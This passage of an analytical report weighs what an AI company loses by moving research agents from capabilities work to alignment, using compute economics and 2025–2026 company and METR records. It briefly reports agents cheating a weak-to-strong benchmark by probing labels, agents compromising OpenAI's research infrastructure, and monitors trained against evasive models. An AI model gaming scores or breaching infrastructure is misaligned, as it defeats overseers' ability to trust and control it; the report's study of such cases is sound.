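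Companies can also use extra copies to make better decisions, for instance by having several agents check the plan for a large test. If each check caught half the mistakes that earlier checks missed, four checks would miss about 6% of mistakes and eight would miss about 0.4%. But copies of one model probably overlook many of the same mistakes, so the last four checks would likely catch fewer than this calculation implies.

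## What company records from 2025 and 2026 show

Between early 2025 and late 2026, research agents took over a large part of the work at AI companies. If a shortage of experiment compute had made their labour nearly worthless, capabilities should have kept improving at about the old pace. Anthropic has published the most on both the agents' labour and the pace of improvement. However, CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

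### How much labour the agents added

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. That rate had been flat from 2021 to 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold figure "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain, because it measures the number of lines of code, not their quality.

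In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with its model Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which the company thinks was somewhat too high. By October, staff using the most capable internal model estimated that they produced around 12 times as much, about double what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. These answers came from informal polls on Slack, and METR considered them very weak evidence.

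Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that Anthropic worked this out from Slack messages and other internal records, using a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Anthropic also counted 30,000 agents in August, but only on its most-used internal platform, so the full number may be higher. Because this count covers a single month, it doesn't show how fast the number grew.

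### How much faster capabilities improved

In August, Anthropic believed that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR published an outside estimate on 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR said the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

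The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, this index has risen 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) as fast as before.

| Measure | Change | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8x from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
| Output of research staff, compared with having no AI | 4x in March 2026, 12x in October | Anthropic's staff |
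| Share of AI research that Claude leads | Under 1% to 26% from February to August 2026 | Anthropic |
| Pace of improvement in capabilities | About 2x since October 2025 | METR, using Anthropic's data |

The estimate of 1.9 depends on how METR analysed the test results. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate drops to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.

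Anyone who looks only at released models can still argue that the pace of progress has hardly changed. Thezvi's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* accepts that those models fit a single jump at Mythos with steady progress otherwise. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released and outsiders can't test.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what drives the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. METR's estimate is still better evidence than a company's claims about itself, since METR chose its own methods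 and took no payment from Anthropic.

METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence on the cause. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one. AI would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than twice and so fits Anthropic's August statement.

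### What this implies for moving agents

METR's estimate allows a very rough calculation of how much a company would lose by moving agents to alignment. If training compute kept growing at its old rate, better algorithms and data must explain the whole acceleration. If algorithms used to improve 3x a year and training compute grew 5x, algorithmic progress has to become about 3.5 times as fast for the overall pace to double. If algorithms used to improve 10x a year and compute grew 4x, it has to become 2.6 times as fast. METR attributes a fifth of the acceleration to causes other than AI. Removing that fifth implies that AI made algorithmic progress 2 to 2.3 times as fast.

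If we know how much AI added to research labour, we can then use the CES formula to find the σ that fits. Suppose labour and compute started with equal weight and experiment compute stayed on its earlier trend. If AI multiplied labour by 4, σ is between about 0.9 and 2.8. If it multiplied labour by 12, σ is only 0.54 to 0.64, because much more labour produced the same acceleration. The table shows how much research effort the company would lose by giving up half its labour.

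| Overall pace compared with before | Loss if AI multiplied labour by 4 | Loss if AI multiplied labour by 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x (METR's main estimate) | 28–37% | 9–15% |
| 1.3x (the low end of METR's range) | 7–14% | 1–2% |

The records are therefore consistent with both small and large losses from moving agents to alignment. But when people exaggerate how much AI helps them, the losses look smaller than they are, because the extra labour seems to have achieved less. So METR's doubts about the 12x figure are a reason to take the higher losses seriously.

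The calculation also treats a better agent as several ordinary ones. Anthropic's agents became both more numerous and more capable, and no published figure separates the effects of the two changes. If most of the acceleration came from better models, the company could lose less by moving copies of them to alignment than the table indicates.

### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

Even if agents have doubled the pace of progress, that acceleration may still depend on the company buying more chips and hiring more people. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without growth in either. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

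return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both tripled each year, so the return is ln 3 ÷ ln 3, or 1. At that return, research effort has to grow as fast as efficiency to keep efficiency improving at a steady rate.

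The last number is the gain of about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index when a model's effective compute rises by a factor of 2.72, or one unit on a natural logarithmic scale. One extra point therefore takes an improvement in algorithms of about 1/6.5, or 15%. At a return of 1, the next improvement of that size takes 15% more research effort to find in the same time. If the extra index point makes the company's research at least 15% more productive, that gain is enough to find the next improvement in the same time.

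To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI added nothing to productivity at the start and multiplied it by 4 at the end, as Anthropic's staff reported. That gives ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 9% per point.

The fourfold gain is the weakest input. People estimated it by judging their own work, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also measures what people produce, while research effort also includes experiments. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises the total by about 60%, or 3% per point.

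| Assumption changed | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| AI doubled productivity instead of quadrupling it | 15% | 4% |
| Labour is only a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |
| Algorithms improve 10x a year instead of 3x | 7% | 9% |

The bottom row, which uses the highest estimate of algorithmic progress cited earlier, reverses the result. But research effort has probably grown faster than 3x a year since agents arrived, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the share of research compute going to internal coding agents is one sign of this.

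An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. Anthropic's staff reported that their output doubled again between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. If output is a fair measure of research effort, the doubling meets the 15% threshold as long as the newer model scores no more than 4.5 points higher. If labour is only a third of research effort, the limit is 1.5 points. Anthropic hasn't published the difference in scores, and the poll behind the doubling is too weak to support a firm conclusion anyway.

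The doubled pace that METR found doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a similar model to show that more chips or researchers can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. Progress can also become self-amplifying before anyone notices an acceleration.

### Why the pace rose less than the labour

Some of the gap between growth in labour and growth in research pace is expected, because at σ = 1, eight times the labour raises research effort only 2.8 times. Outsiders would still like to know why the gain wasn't larger, and each likely cause would leave different evidence in a company's records.

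If experiment compute was scarce, teams that received more chips should have moved faster even with the same agents and reviewers, and experiments should have spent longer waiting to start. No company has published queue times or compared teams in this way. METR saw no sign that compute, data or algorithms would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. But it said its understanding of these limits changed several times during the review and it wasn't confident in the conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis. Premise 1, that compute is the limit, therefore has no direct support from company records, and METR's impression counts slightly against it.

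If human review were in short supply, finished work would pile up even when chips were available to test it. Some public evidence suggests this has happened. Anthropic says that human code review became a bottleneck as its staff produced more code, and that they now have far more ideas and tools than they can pursue. It has since added an automated reviewer that checks every proposed change. In a retrospective test, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's chatbot website. But merged code still grew eightfold, so slow review can't have held engineering back very much. Code review also may not be what limits research.

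If agents lack judgement, they should carry out experiments very well but choose them badly, and Anthropic's tests fit this pattern. When asked to speed up the code for training a small model, Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The model was much less impressive at choosing what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments when researchers had gone off course and had another copy of Claude judge whether their next step or the model's suggestion was better. The judge chose Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it chose the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. According to McCandlish, METR also found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

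Another possibility is that the remaining problems are harder. In that case, each gain would take more effort even if a company expanded its agents, chips and reviewers together. Outsiders would need several years of figures for research effort and algorithmic efficiency to check this, and no frontier company publishes them. Increasing difficulty alone is a poor explanation, because it would have had to jump just as agents arrived. However, agents may use up the easy improvements quickly. Cunningham and colleagues list this among the best evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration.

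If the gains are only delayed, they should appear later without any change in chips, staff or agents. An idea that an agent finds in March may have to wait for a training run that ends in September. Burtsev shows that this wait limits how fast gains can compound. If a gain grows by 20% with each six-month development cycle, it can grow by at most 44% in a year, however many agents the company runs.

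The public record fits delay fairly well. Anthropic estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Opus 5.5 and 1.7 times in its card for Haiku 5.5, and METR estimated 1.9 times after adding newer unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that three of these models finished training between July and October. Delay would produce such a rise, but chance could too, since METR's margin of error covers all three figures.

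These explanations can all be true at once, and the evidence is strongest for delayed gains, weak judgement and slow human review. This complicates the argument for moving agents to alignment at little loss to capabilities research, because weak judgement and slow review could hold the agents back in alignment too. If the gains are merely late, today's records understate the agents' value to capabilities research.

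### Whether the index misses part of the gain

Some people think agents speed up research much more than the index suggests. Their best evidence is the effect of the unreleased models, since an index of public models lags behind what companies have already achieved. Anthropic also notes faster progress on another measure, the length of the software tasks AI can complete, which has been doubling about every four months and used to double every seven.

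Agents also do valuable work that no capability test would measure. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error in Anthropic's software a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that capability benchmarks may not reflect how much research companies have automated. They propose tracking other figures, such as the share of a company's research spending that goes to capital rather than people.

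But work like those fixes might never have happened without AI, because it wasn't worth four years of anyone's time, and it may add little to the next model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control* also points out that Anthropic's figures don't separate gains due to AI from those due to more compute, more data and human research.

The index may exaggerate the acceleration. It measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, and agents are probably best at improving models on those tasks. Cunningham and colleagues expect narrow acceleration like this to come before broad acceleration. METR adds that progress may have been unusually slow from 2023 to 2025, in which case part of the doubling is a return to normal.

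## Agents run on the same chips as experiments

Premise 3 is that moving agents to alignment takes no scarce compute away from capabilities research. This is false if the agents' chips could have run experiments instead. A compute shortage raises the opportunity cost (the value of the best other use) of everything that runs on chips, including alignment agents.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of agent compute a day at the prices customers pay, and the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. At $2 per chip-hour, $600 would rent 12 or 13 chips around the clock, and $7,000 would rent about 146. The agents probably use fewer chips than this, because customer prices normally cover more than the cost of the chips.

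Inference Magazine applies its warning about extra researchers to agents too. It argues that a company short of experiment compute should run no agents unless their ideas are better than those of its best people. This argument concerns agents that supply ideas, so the tens of thousands of agents that companies now run don't refute it. At OpenAI, agents mostly write code, give technical help and monitor runs, and high-level planning is a minimal fraction of their output. An agent that repairs a crashed run can justify the chips it uses even if it contributes no ideas.

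### What a share of spending shows

A company that divides its budget efficiently gets the same extra research from the last dollar it spends on each input. Cunningham and colleagues use this condition to derive the link described earlier between spending shares and research effort.

Let g be the extra research effort per dollar, X the quantity of an input and p its price. One more unit of the input then adds g × p to research effort R. The derivation also assumes constant returns, so that 1% more of every input gives 1% more research effort. Under constant returns, R equals the sum of each input's quantity times what one more unit of it adds (mathematicians call this Euler's theorem). Here that sum is g × total spending. Therefore:

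% change in R per 1% change in X = (g × p × X) ÷ (g × total spending) = the input's share of spending

The assumption of constant returns is less restrictive than it looks. Research effort is an index with no natural units, so any diminishing returns can be included in the next step, where effort turns into discoveries.

If agents take 10% of research spending, having 1% fewer agents reduces research effort by 0.1%, and moving half the agents to alignment reduces it by about 5%. Both figures assume that the research also loses the chips those agents run on.

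The 5% figure is an approximation that works best for small moves. For large moves, the loss depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between agents and everything else the company buys. The table shows the exact losses if nothing else changes.

| σ | Loss from moving a tenth of the agents | Loss from moving half | Loss from moving nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 9% | 47% |
| 0.71 | 1% | 8% | 30% |
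| 1 | 1% | 7% | 21% |
| 2.58 | 1% | 6% | 12% |

A low σ makes the loss larger here, as it did earlier for a company whose inputs are balanced now.

The company can avoid the worst of these losses by switching some experiment chips to running new capabilities agents after the move. If it could rebalance all its inputs, it would divide 95% of its old budget in the old proportions and, with constant returns, do 95% as much research, whatever σ is. It can't turn researchers into chips, so the actual loss would be a little more than 5%.

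Moving half the agents slows capabilities research by 5%, which counts as cheap by the definition used earlier. The slowdown is small because agents are a small part of this company's budget, not because it has a surplus of labour. Moving them slows capabilities research about as much as cutting any other 5% of its spending would.

Managers may misjudge what their inputs are worth, but agents and experiments are still easier to compare with each other than with people. When both run on the same chips, the price of a chip cancels out, so counting chips is enough to compare spending on the two. A company that gives experiments nine times as many chips as agents is acting as if 1% more experiment compute would add nine times as much to its research as 1% more agents.

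### When half the agents add nothing

A company may also divide its chips badly between experiments and agents. Suppose it uses 90 units of chips for experiments and 10 for agents, and half the agents add nothing. If it moves those agents and their 5 units of chips to alignment, capabilities research continues unchanged, so the move seems to have no downside.

But the company could have switched the useless agents off and used their chips for experiments. Experiment compute would have risen from 90 units to 95, or by 5.6%, and research effort by up to as much. If the company moves the agents to alignment instead, it gives up that gain, even if they never run an experiment there. After a year, by the earlier conversion from effort to time, it is about 8 days behind where it could have been.

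The full 5.6% applies in the situation assumed by the argument that moving agents to alignment gives up little other research. If research effort has constant returns and extra labour adds nothing, 1% more experiment compute gives 1% more research effort. The shortage that makes the agents' labour worthless therefore also makes their chips valuable for experiments, so premises 1 and 3 are in tension.

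The gain would be smaller if something besides compute also limited research. Sholto Douglas's guess about the Gemini programme implies that its pace scales with compute to the power of 0.7, which would reduce the gain to 3.9%. If finished results are already going unreviewed because nobody has time, the gain could be close to zero.

The balanced company lost 5% by moving half its agents, and this one lost up to 5.6%, even though the agents it moved were doing nothing useful. In both cases, the loss depends on the share of chips that leaves with the agents. If all the agents had run on 1 unit of chips, with 99 units on experiments, this company would have lost at most 0.5% by moving the useless half.

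A company could easily end up with agents like these. If researchers have to queue for experiment chips but can start agents freely, each will keep adding agents until another would be no use to her. She has no reason to consider how useful a colleague's experiment on the same chips would have been.

Managers might also never notice that the agents are useless. If the company would otherwise have left them running on capabilities research, it loses nothing by moving them to alignment. The 5.6% loss is measured against what a well-run company would do, so it overstates the loss for a company that would have left the agents running.

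### When the chips have no better use

Moving surplus agents to alignment also takes no compute from experiments if the agents' chips couldn't have helped with experiments anyway. The chips might be unable to train models, or be available only at quiet hours. A contract might restrict their use, or the company might take too long to reassign them. There is little public evidence for most of these constraints.

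Some chips are better at running models (inference) than at training them. *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle*, by the private-company research firm Sacra, lists $20 billion of "inference capacity" that OpenAI is buying from the chip maker Cerebras. That term doesn't mean the chips can't train models. Even if they can't, capabilities researchers can use them to test models and generate artificial training data, which are both inference. Reinforcement learning also uses inference, because a model makes many attempts at a task before each adjustment. A company could also serve customers on the specialised chips, freeing general-purpose chips for experiments. Specialised chips would create a surplus only if the company had more of them than all these uses could absorb.

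The location of the chips may matter as much as their capability. A large test needs thousands of closely linked chips, whereas agents can run on small groups of chips in different places. If the chips running the surplus agents are scattered, the company can't use them for a large test, but it can move small tests onto them and free chips in the main cluster. In the earlier example with twenty ideas, small and medium tests used a sixth of the experiment compute. A sixth of 90 units is 15, three times what the surplus agents would release.

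Quiet hours look more promising, because a company needs enough chips to serve customers at the busiest time of day, and some of those chips have less to do at night. An agent can use a chip overnight, then pause between commands and release it in the morning. But a small experiment can do nearly the same if it saves its progress, and so can any customer's job that isn't urgent. Companies also have good reason to keep their chips busy, since switching one off saves little. Inference Magazine puts electricity at only 10–15% of the cost of owning a chip.

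No AI company seems to have published how many of its chips are idle at each hour. In a July 2026 article about making GPT-5.6 cheaper to run, OpenAI described a "compute-constrained world where model demand is growing faster than capacity". That makes a large reserve of idle chips unlikely, although a company can be short of chips at noon and have some to spare at night.

Even when a lab has a fixed contract for its chips, agents running on them take up capacity that experiments could use. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of the compute they use from cloud companies. Sacra lists OpenAI contracts worth $300 billion with Oracle and $138 billion with Amazon. If OpenAI can't return chips it doesn't need, running agents on them adds little to its bill, but running experiments on them would add just as little.

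A contract would make the surplus real only if it let the company run models on the chips but not train them, and there seems to be no public evidence that these contracts do this. Fixed contracts do stop a company from moving money between chips and salaries, so the shares it spends on people and compute may be a poor guide to their value, even when it divides its compute sensibly between agents and experiments.

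A recent case at OpenAI gives better evidence of how quickly a company can reassign its chips. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to higher-security research environments. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the total allocation fell by only about 2%. OpenAI also says researchers reported finding other uses for compute the new rules freed.

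Those chips moved from one kind of training to another, so the episode doesn't directly show how fast a company could move chips from agents to experiments. Reassignment can also take longer. On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that its training depended on. Reinforcement learning then used far less compute while teams adapted to the new restrictions. Delays like these could create a real surplus for days or weeks, but probably not for years.

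The July shutdown suggests one situation in which alignment agents could run on spare chips for longer. If a company or a regulator stops a whole class of capabilities experiments, alignment agents could use the chips reserved for those experiments with little harm to capabilities research. This would work only if the rule also kept the chips from going to other capabilities work, which is where most of Astra's chips went in August. OpenAI suggests that discussions about the pace of AI should cover how best to use compute that comes under new controls.

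### How fast agents' share of compute is growing

How much a company gives up by moving agents to alignment therefore depends heavily on what share of its research chips they use, and no frontier company seems to publish that share. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the 9 July announcement of that model, comes closest, reporting that "the share of research compute devoted to internal coding inference grew 100-fold" over the previous six months. OpenAI didn't say what the share was at the start or the end, and it cautioned that such figures don't by themselves measure research progress.

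The starting share can't have been more than 1%, since no share can exceed 100%. It was probably far lower, because OpenAI still needed most of its research chips for experiments and training. The table shows what a few possible starting shares would imply for moving half the agents in July.

| Share of research compute in January | Share in July | Loss if the company was in balance | Most it could lose if half the agents added nothing |
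|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.05% | 5% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 5% | 5.6% |
| 0.3% | 30% | 15% | 21% |

These losses count only chips and assume the company can rebalance them. Including researchers' pay would make the losses smaller, since chips would then be only part of the budget. But whatever the starting share was, the loss from moving half the agents rose about a hundredfold in six months if OpenAI kept its spending in balance. In January, OpenAI would have lost almost nothing by moving half of them, but alignment would have gained very little labour.

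OpenAI's figures for individual researchers suggest that the upper rows of the table apply. If a tenth of them used at least $7,000 of agent compute a day and the next 40% used at least $600, the average was at least $940 a day. At customer prices, that is about $235 million per 1,000 people over 250 working days. OpenAI's R&D compute cost around $5 billion in 2024 and almost certainly costs far more now, so a research staff of a few thousand may have used only a few percent of that compute in August. This is a rough guess, because a few people running huge groups of agents could raise the average a lot.

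Even if agents' share of research compute was low in the summer, it may not have stayed low. A hundredfold increase in six months means doubling about every four weeks. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* noted in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month. If agents used 3% of research compute in July and their share kept doubling monthly, it would reach 24% by October. Moving half of them would then reduce a balanced company's research effort by about 12% instead of 1.5%.

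Other OpenAI figures suggest slower growth. Its internal agents processed only about 22 times as many tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) over the same six months. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use in the research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. The hundredfold figure may be higher because the agents switched to models that need more compute per token, or because use grew faster in research than in the company as a whole. OpenAI may also have moved its coding agents from chips meant for customers to research chips, in which case the hundredfold figure would overstate the growth in the agents' compute use.

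The increase is also evidence about premise 2, that beyond some number an extra agent adds little. Cunningham and colleagues think it suggests that AI has become much more valuable in research. OpenAI probably wouldn't have increased agents' share of its research compute so quickly if it had believed that the most recently added agents contributed nothing. Its managers could have been wrong, or could have wanted to promote the company's product. They may also have seen less reason to limit agents' use of compute when agents used so few chips.

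The growth is also surprising if σ is below 1. In that case, under the CES formula, an input that gets cheaper takes a smaller share of spending, because the company has little use for more of it. Agents' work has become cheaper, but its share of spending has risen sharply. Agents may be good substitutes for other inputs, or they may have become able to do more kinds of work.

The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* allows for the second explanation. In it, research consists of many tasks that can't easily replace one another, and only people can do some of them. As AI learns to do more of these tasks, more of research depends on the compute that runs agents. This can raise agents' share of spending even when σ is low. Once AI stops taking over new tasks, cheaper agents would lower that share again, and diverting agents to alignment would slow capabilities progress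 less.

That paper also cites an estimate that the compute AI needs to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science falls by a factor of about 3.2 a year. The estimate is based on the prices of openly available models and adjusts for improvements in hardware. If the same holds for research agents, a company that kept a fixed number of equally skilled agents on alignment would need less than a third as much compute for them after a year.

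## Whether alignment research can use the agents without large experiments

When a company moves agents to alignment, the chips that run them also go to alignment, and the agents may need more chips for experiments. Premise 4 is that alignment has enough useful work for these agents that requires only modest experiments. Some alignment work needs almost no experiments, while some could use more compute than it takes to train a frontier model.

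### Compute needs by kind of work

Jan Wehner's forecast, *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, gives alignment theory 10 out of 10 for how much extra labour helps it, compared with extra compute. Theorists use argument and mathematics to work out what could go wrong in an AI system and which methods ought to prevent it, so an agent doing theory needs little besides the chips it runs on. But theory gets only 1.38 for the quality of its feedback, the lowest of the ten research areas, because theorists' progress is very hard to judge. A company could therefore run thousands of agents on theory with hardly any experiments, but it might not know what they had achieved.

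Evaluations test what a model can do or how it behaves, and they mostly use inference compute. Small models need very little of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner checked the general abilities of small models with 700 questions, which took minutes on one chip. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, imagines that agents could build and maintain a million complex test scenarios. Long tests cost more. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour to run an agent, and at that price a hundred 48-hour tests would cost about $19,000 for every version of a model.

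Interpretability projects vary the most in how much compute they need. Researchers often break a model's internal activity into "features", patterns that respond to a recognisable thing such as a place name. Hobbhahn thinks agents could soon label features and try out small variations on existing tools, because that work mostly needs labour. But Anthropic's researchers expected that finding every feature in a frontier model would take much more compute than training the model. Nobody seems to have published what an interpretability project run by agents costs.

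Monitoring, in which one model watches another for bad behaviour, could also use a lot of compute. Hobbhahn suggests training a monitor against a model that keeps learning to evade it, and thinks a company could spend more than $1 million on this and still see steady gains. He wants more safety methods that improve predictably with compute, and asks which of them could make good use of $1 billion. If researchers find such methods, premise 4 will become less true, because very large experiments will then be useful for alignment.

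Studies of automated alignment researchers at Anthropic give example costs for two other kinds of work, overseeing stronger models and training away bad behaviour.

### Nine agents on the problem of weak supervision

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, by training a strong model on labels from a weaker one, some of which are wrong. They measure success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR. Suppose the weak model answers 60% of questions correctly, and the strong model would reach 80% if it trained on correct labels. If the strong model reaches 75% with the weak model's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.75.

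In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on this problem. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion, so each training run took less than two hours. The agents chose their own experiments and shared their findings on a forum. For comparison, two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods.

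The best human result was a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than they are, because they could submit unlimited answers and see a score each time. This let them select methods that did well on that particular test. Some also cheated, for example by changing a single answer and checking whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the company detected and disqualified such entries. It also reports that, on new kinds of data, the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the model worse at coding.

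The researchers then tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method in its summary, but Wen and colleagues describe a method that matches one that had scored 0.78. They tested only one idea and suspect that they set it up badly. Still, they found that the agents tended to exploit quirks of the models and data they were working with.

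An alignment method that works on a 4-billion-parameter model may fail on a frontier model, and researchers have to use a large model to find out. Capabilities researchers have the same difficulty with small tests. But alignment researchers may not need to train the large model from scratch, because they can often start from one that the company has already trained.

### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

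In August 2026, Chen and colleagues gave agents the more practical job of finding ways to train bad behaviour out of small models. They picked ten behaviours that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, agreeing with users who are wrong, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour, using a model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method got one chip for about 30 minutes, and the agents kept trying new methods for up to 48 hours.

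The agents were scored on how much of the gap between the model's original behaviour and perfect behaviour their method closed, averaged over three to five public tests. The agents weren't allowed to have a stronger model write the training examples. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

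Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people $150 an hour to propose methods. All had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. They could spend up to eight hours, and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest between people and agents. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its lead may be luck. Researchers at frontier companies might also have had better ideas. But the study shows that agents can cheaply try many plausible fixes, and an alignment team can then examine the few that look best.

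Starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results. But in April, giving each agent a different vague starting point had helped a lot, because agents without one soon settled on similar ideas. The August agents also converged, and 98% of their methods for the problem of agreeing with users used the same basic approach. Extra copies may therefore duplicate each other's work in alignment, as they do in capabilities research.

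The fixes for all ten failures also made the models worse at following detailed instructions, and for five of the failures their scores fell by 9.5 to 12 points. The study's check for lost abilities did not reject these methods because it could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points.

In the most relevant test for premise 4, Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. It tried more than 50 sets of training data in around 60 hours. The best set, which contained about 2,400 examples, raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. If each example ran to 2,000 tokens, the set contained about 5 million tokens, while developers train large models on more than 10 trillion. This kind of work needs access to a frontier model but very little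 training.

The result may not extend to harder problems. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement would survive the long reinforcement learning that frontier models go through. They also warn that some failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days, in which case researchers would need many long runs to see them. Another version of the paper has a narrower title that fits the evidence better, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

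### How the studies split their compute

Neither study reports how much compute went to running agents and how much to experiments. The April study gives only the combined cost, but the August study gives enough detail to estimate the split roughly.

Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour cost $960. Training 150 methods for half an hour each takes 75 chip-hours, which cost $150 at the $2 per chip-hour used earlier. If each agent kept its chip for the full 48 hours, the experiments cost $480 instead. Experiments in the August study therefore cost roughly $0.20 to $0.50 for every dollar spent on agents. The ratio of experiment chips to agent chips is probably higher, because $4 is a customer price and customers normally pay more than the chips cost.

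If the April agents also cost $4 an hour, running them cost $3,200 of the $18,000 and the experiments cost $14,800, or about $4.60 for every dollar spent on agents. But the April agents were a different model in a different set-up, so their hourly cost may have been different. At $11 an hour, the split would have been about even. So alignment work with small models can still use more compute for experiments than for agents, and the April study may have done so.

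The cost of small experiments also adds up. If Anthropic moved 15,000 of its 30,000 agents to work like this for a full year, the agents and their experiments would cost about $2.9 billion at the April study's rate of $22 an hour per agent. That is 7% of what Anthropic spends on compute at its recent rate. At $6 an hour, which covers an agent and one chip in the August study, they would cost about $800 million, or 2%. Anthropic could afford either, but it might run out of well-defined problems first, since the August study needed only 50 agents to work on all ten failures at once.

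### What happens if alignment needs experiments too

If alignment is as short of experiment compute as capabilities research, moving only the agents does little for alignment, but moving experiment compute with them slows capabilities research a lot. Suppose the company with 90 units of chips for experiments and 10 for agents moves half its agents, or 5 units, to alignment. The total it gives up depends on how many experiments the agents need there. The table counts only chips. The third column applies if the company had divided its chips sensibly and can rebalance them after the move, and the last applies if the agents it moved had been adding nothing.

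| Experiments needed per unit of agents | Total moved | Slowdown if the company was in balance | Slowdown if those agents added nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 units | 5% | 0% |
| 1 unit | 10 units | 10% | 5.6% |
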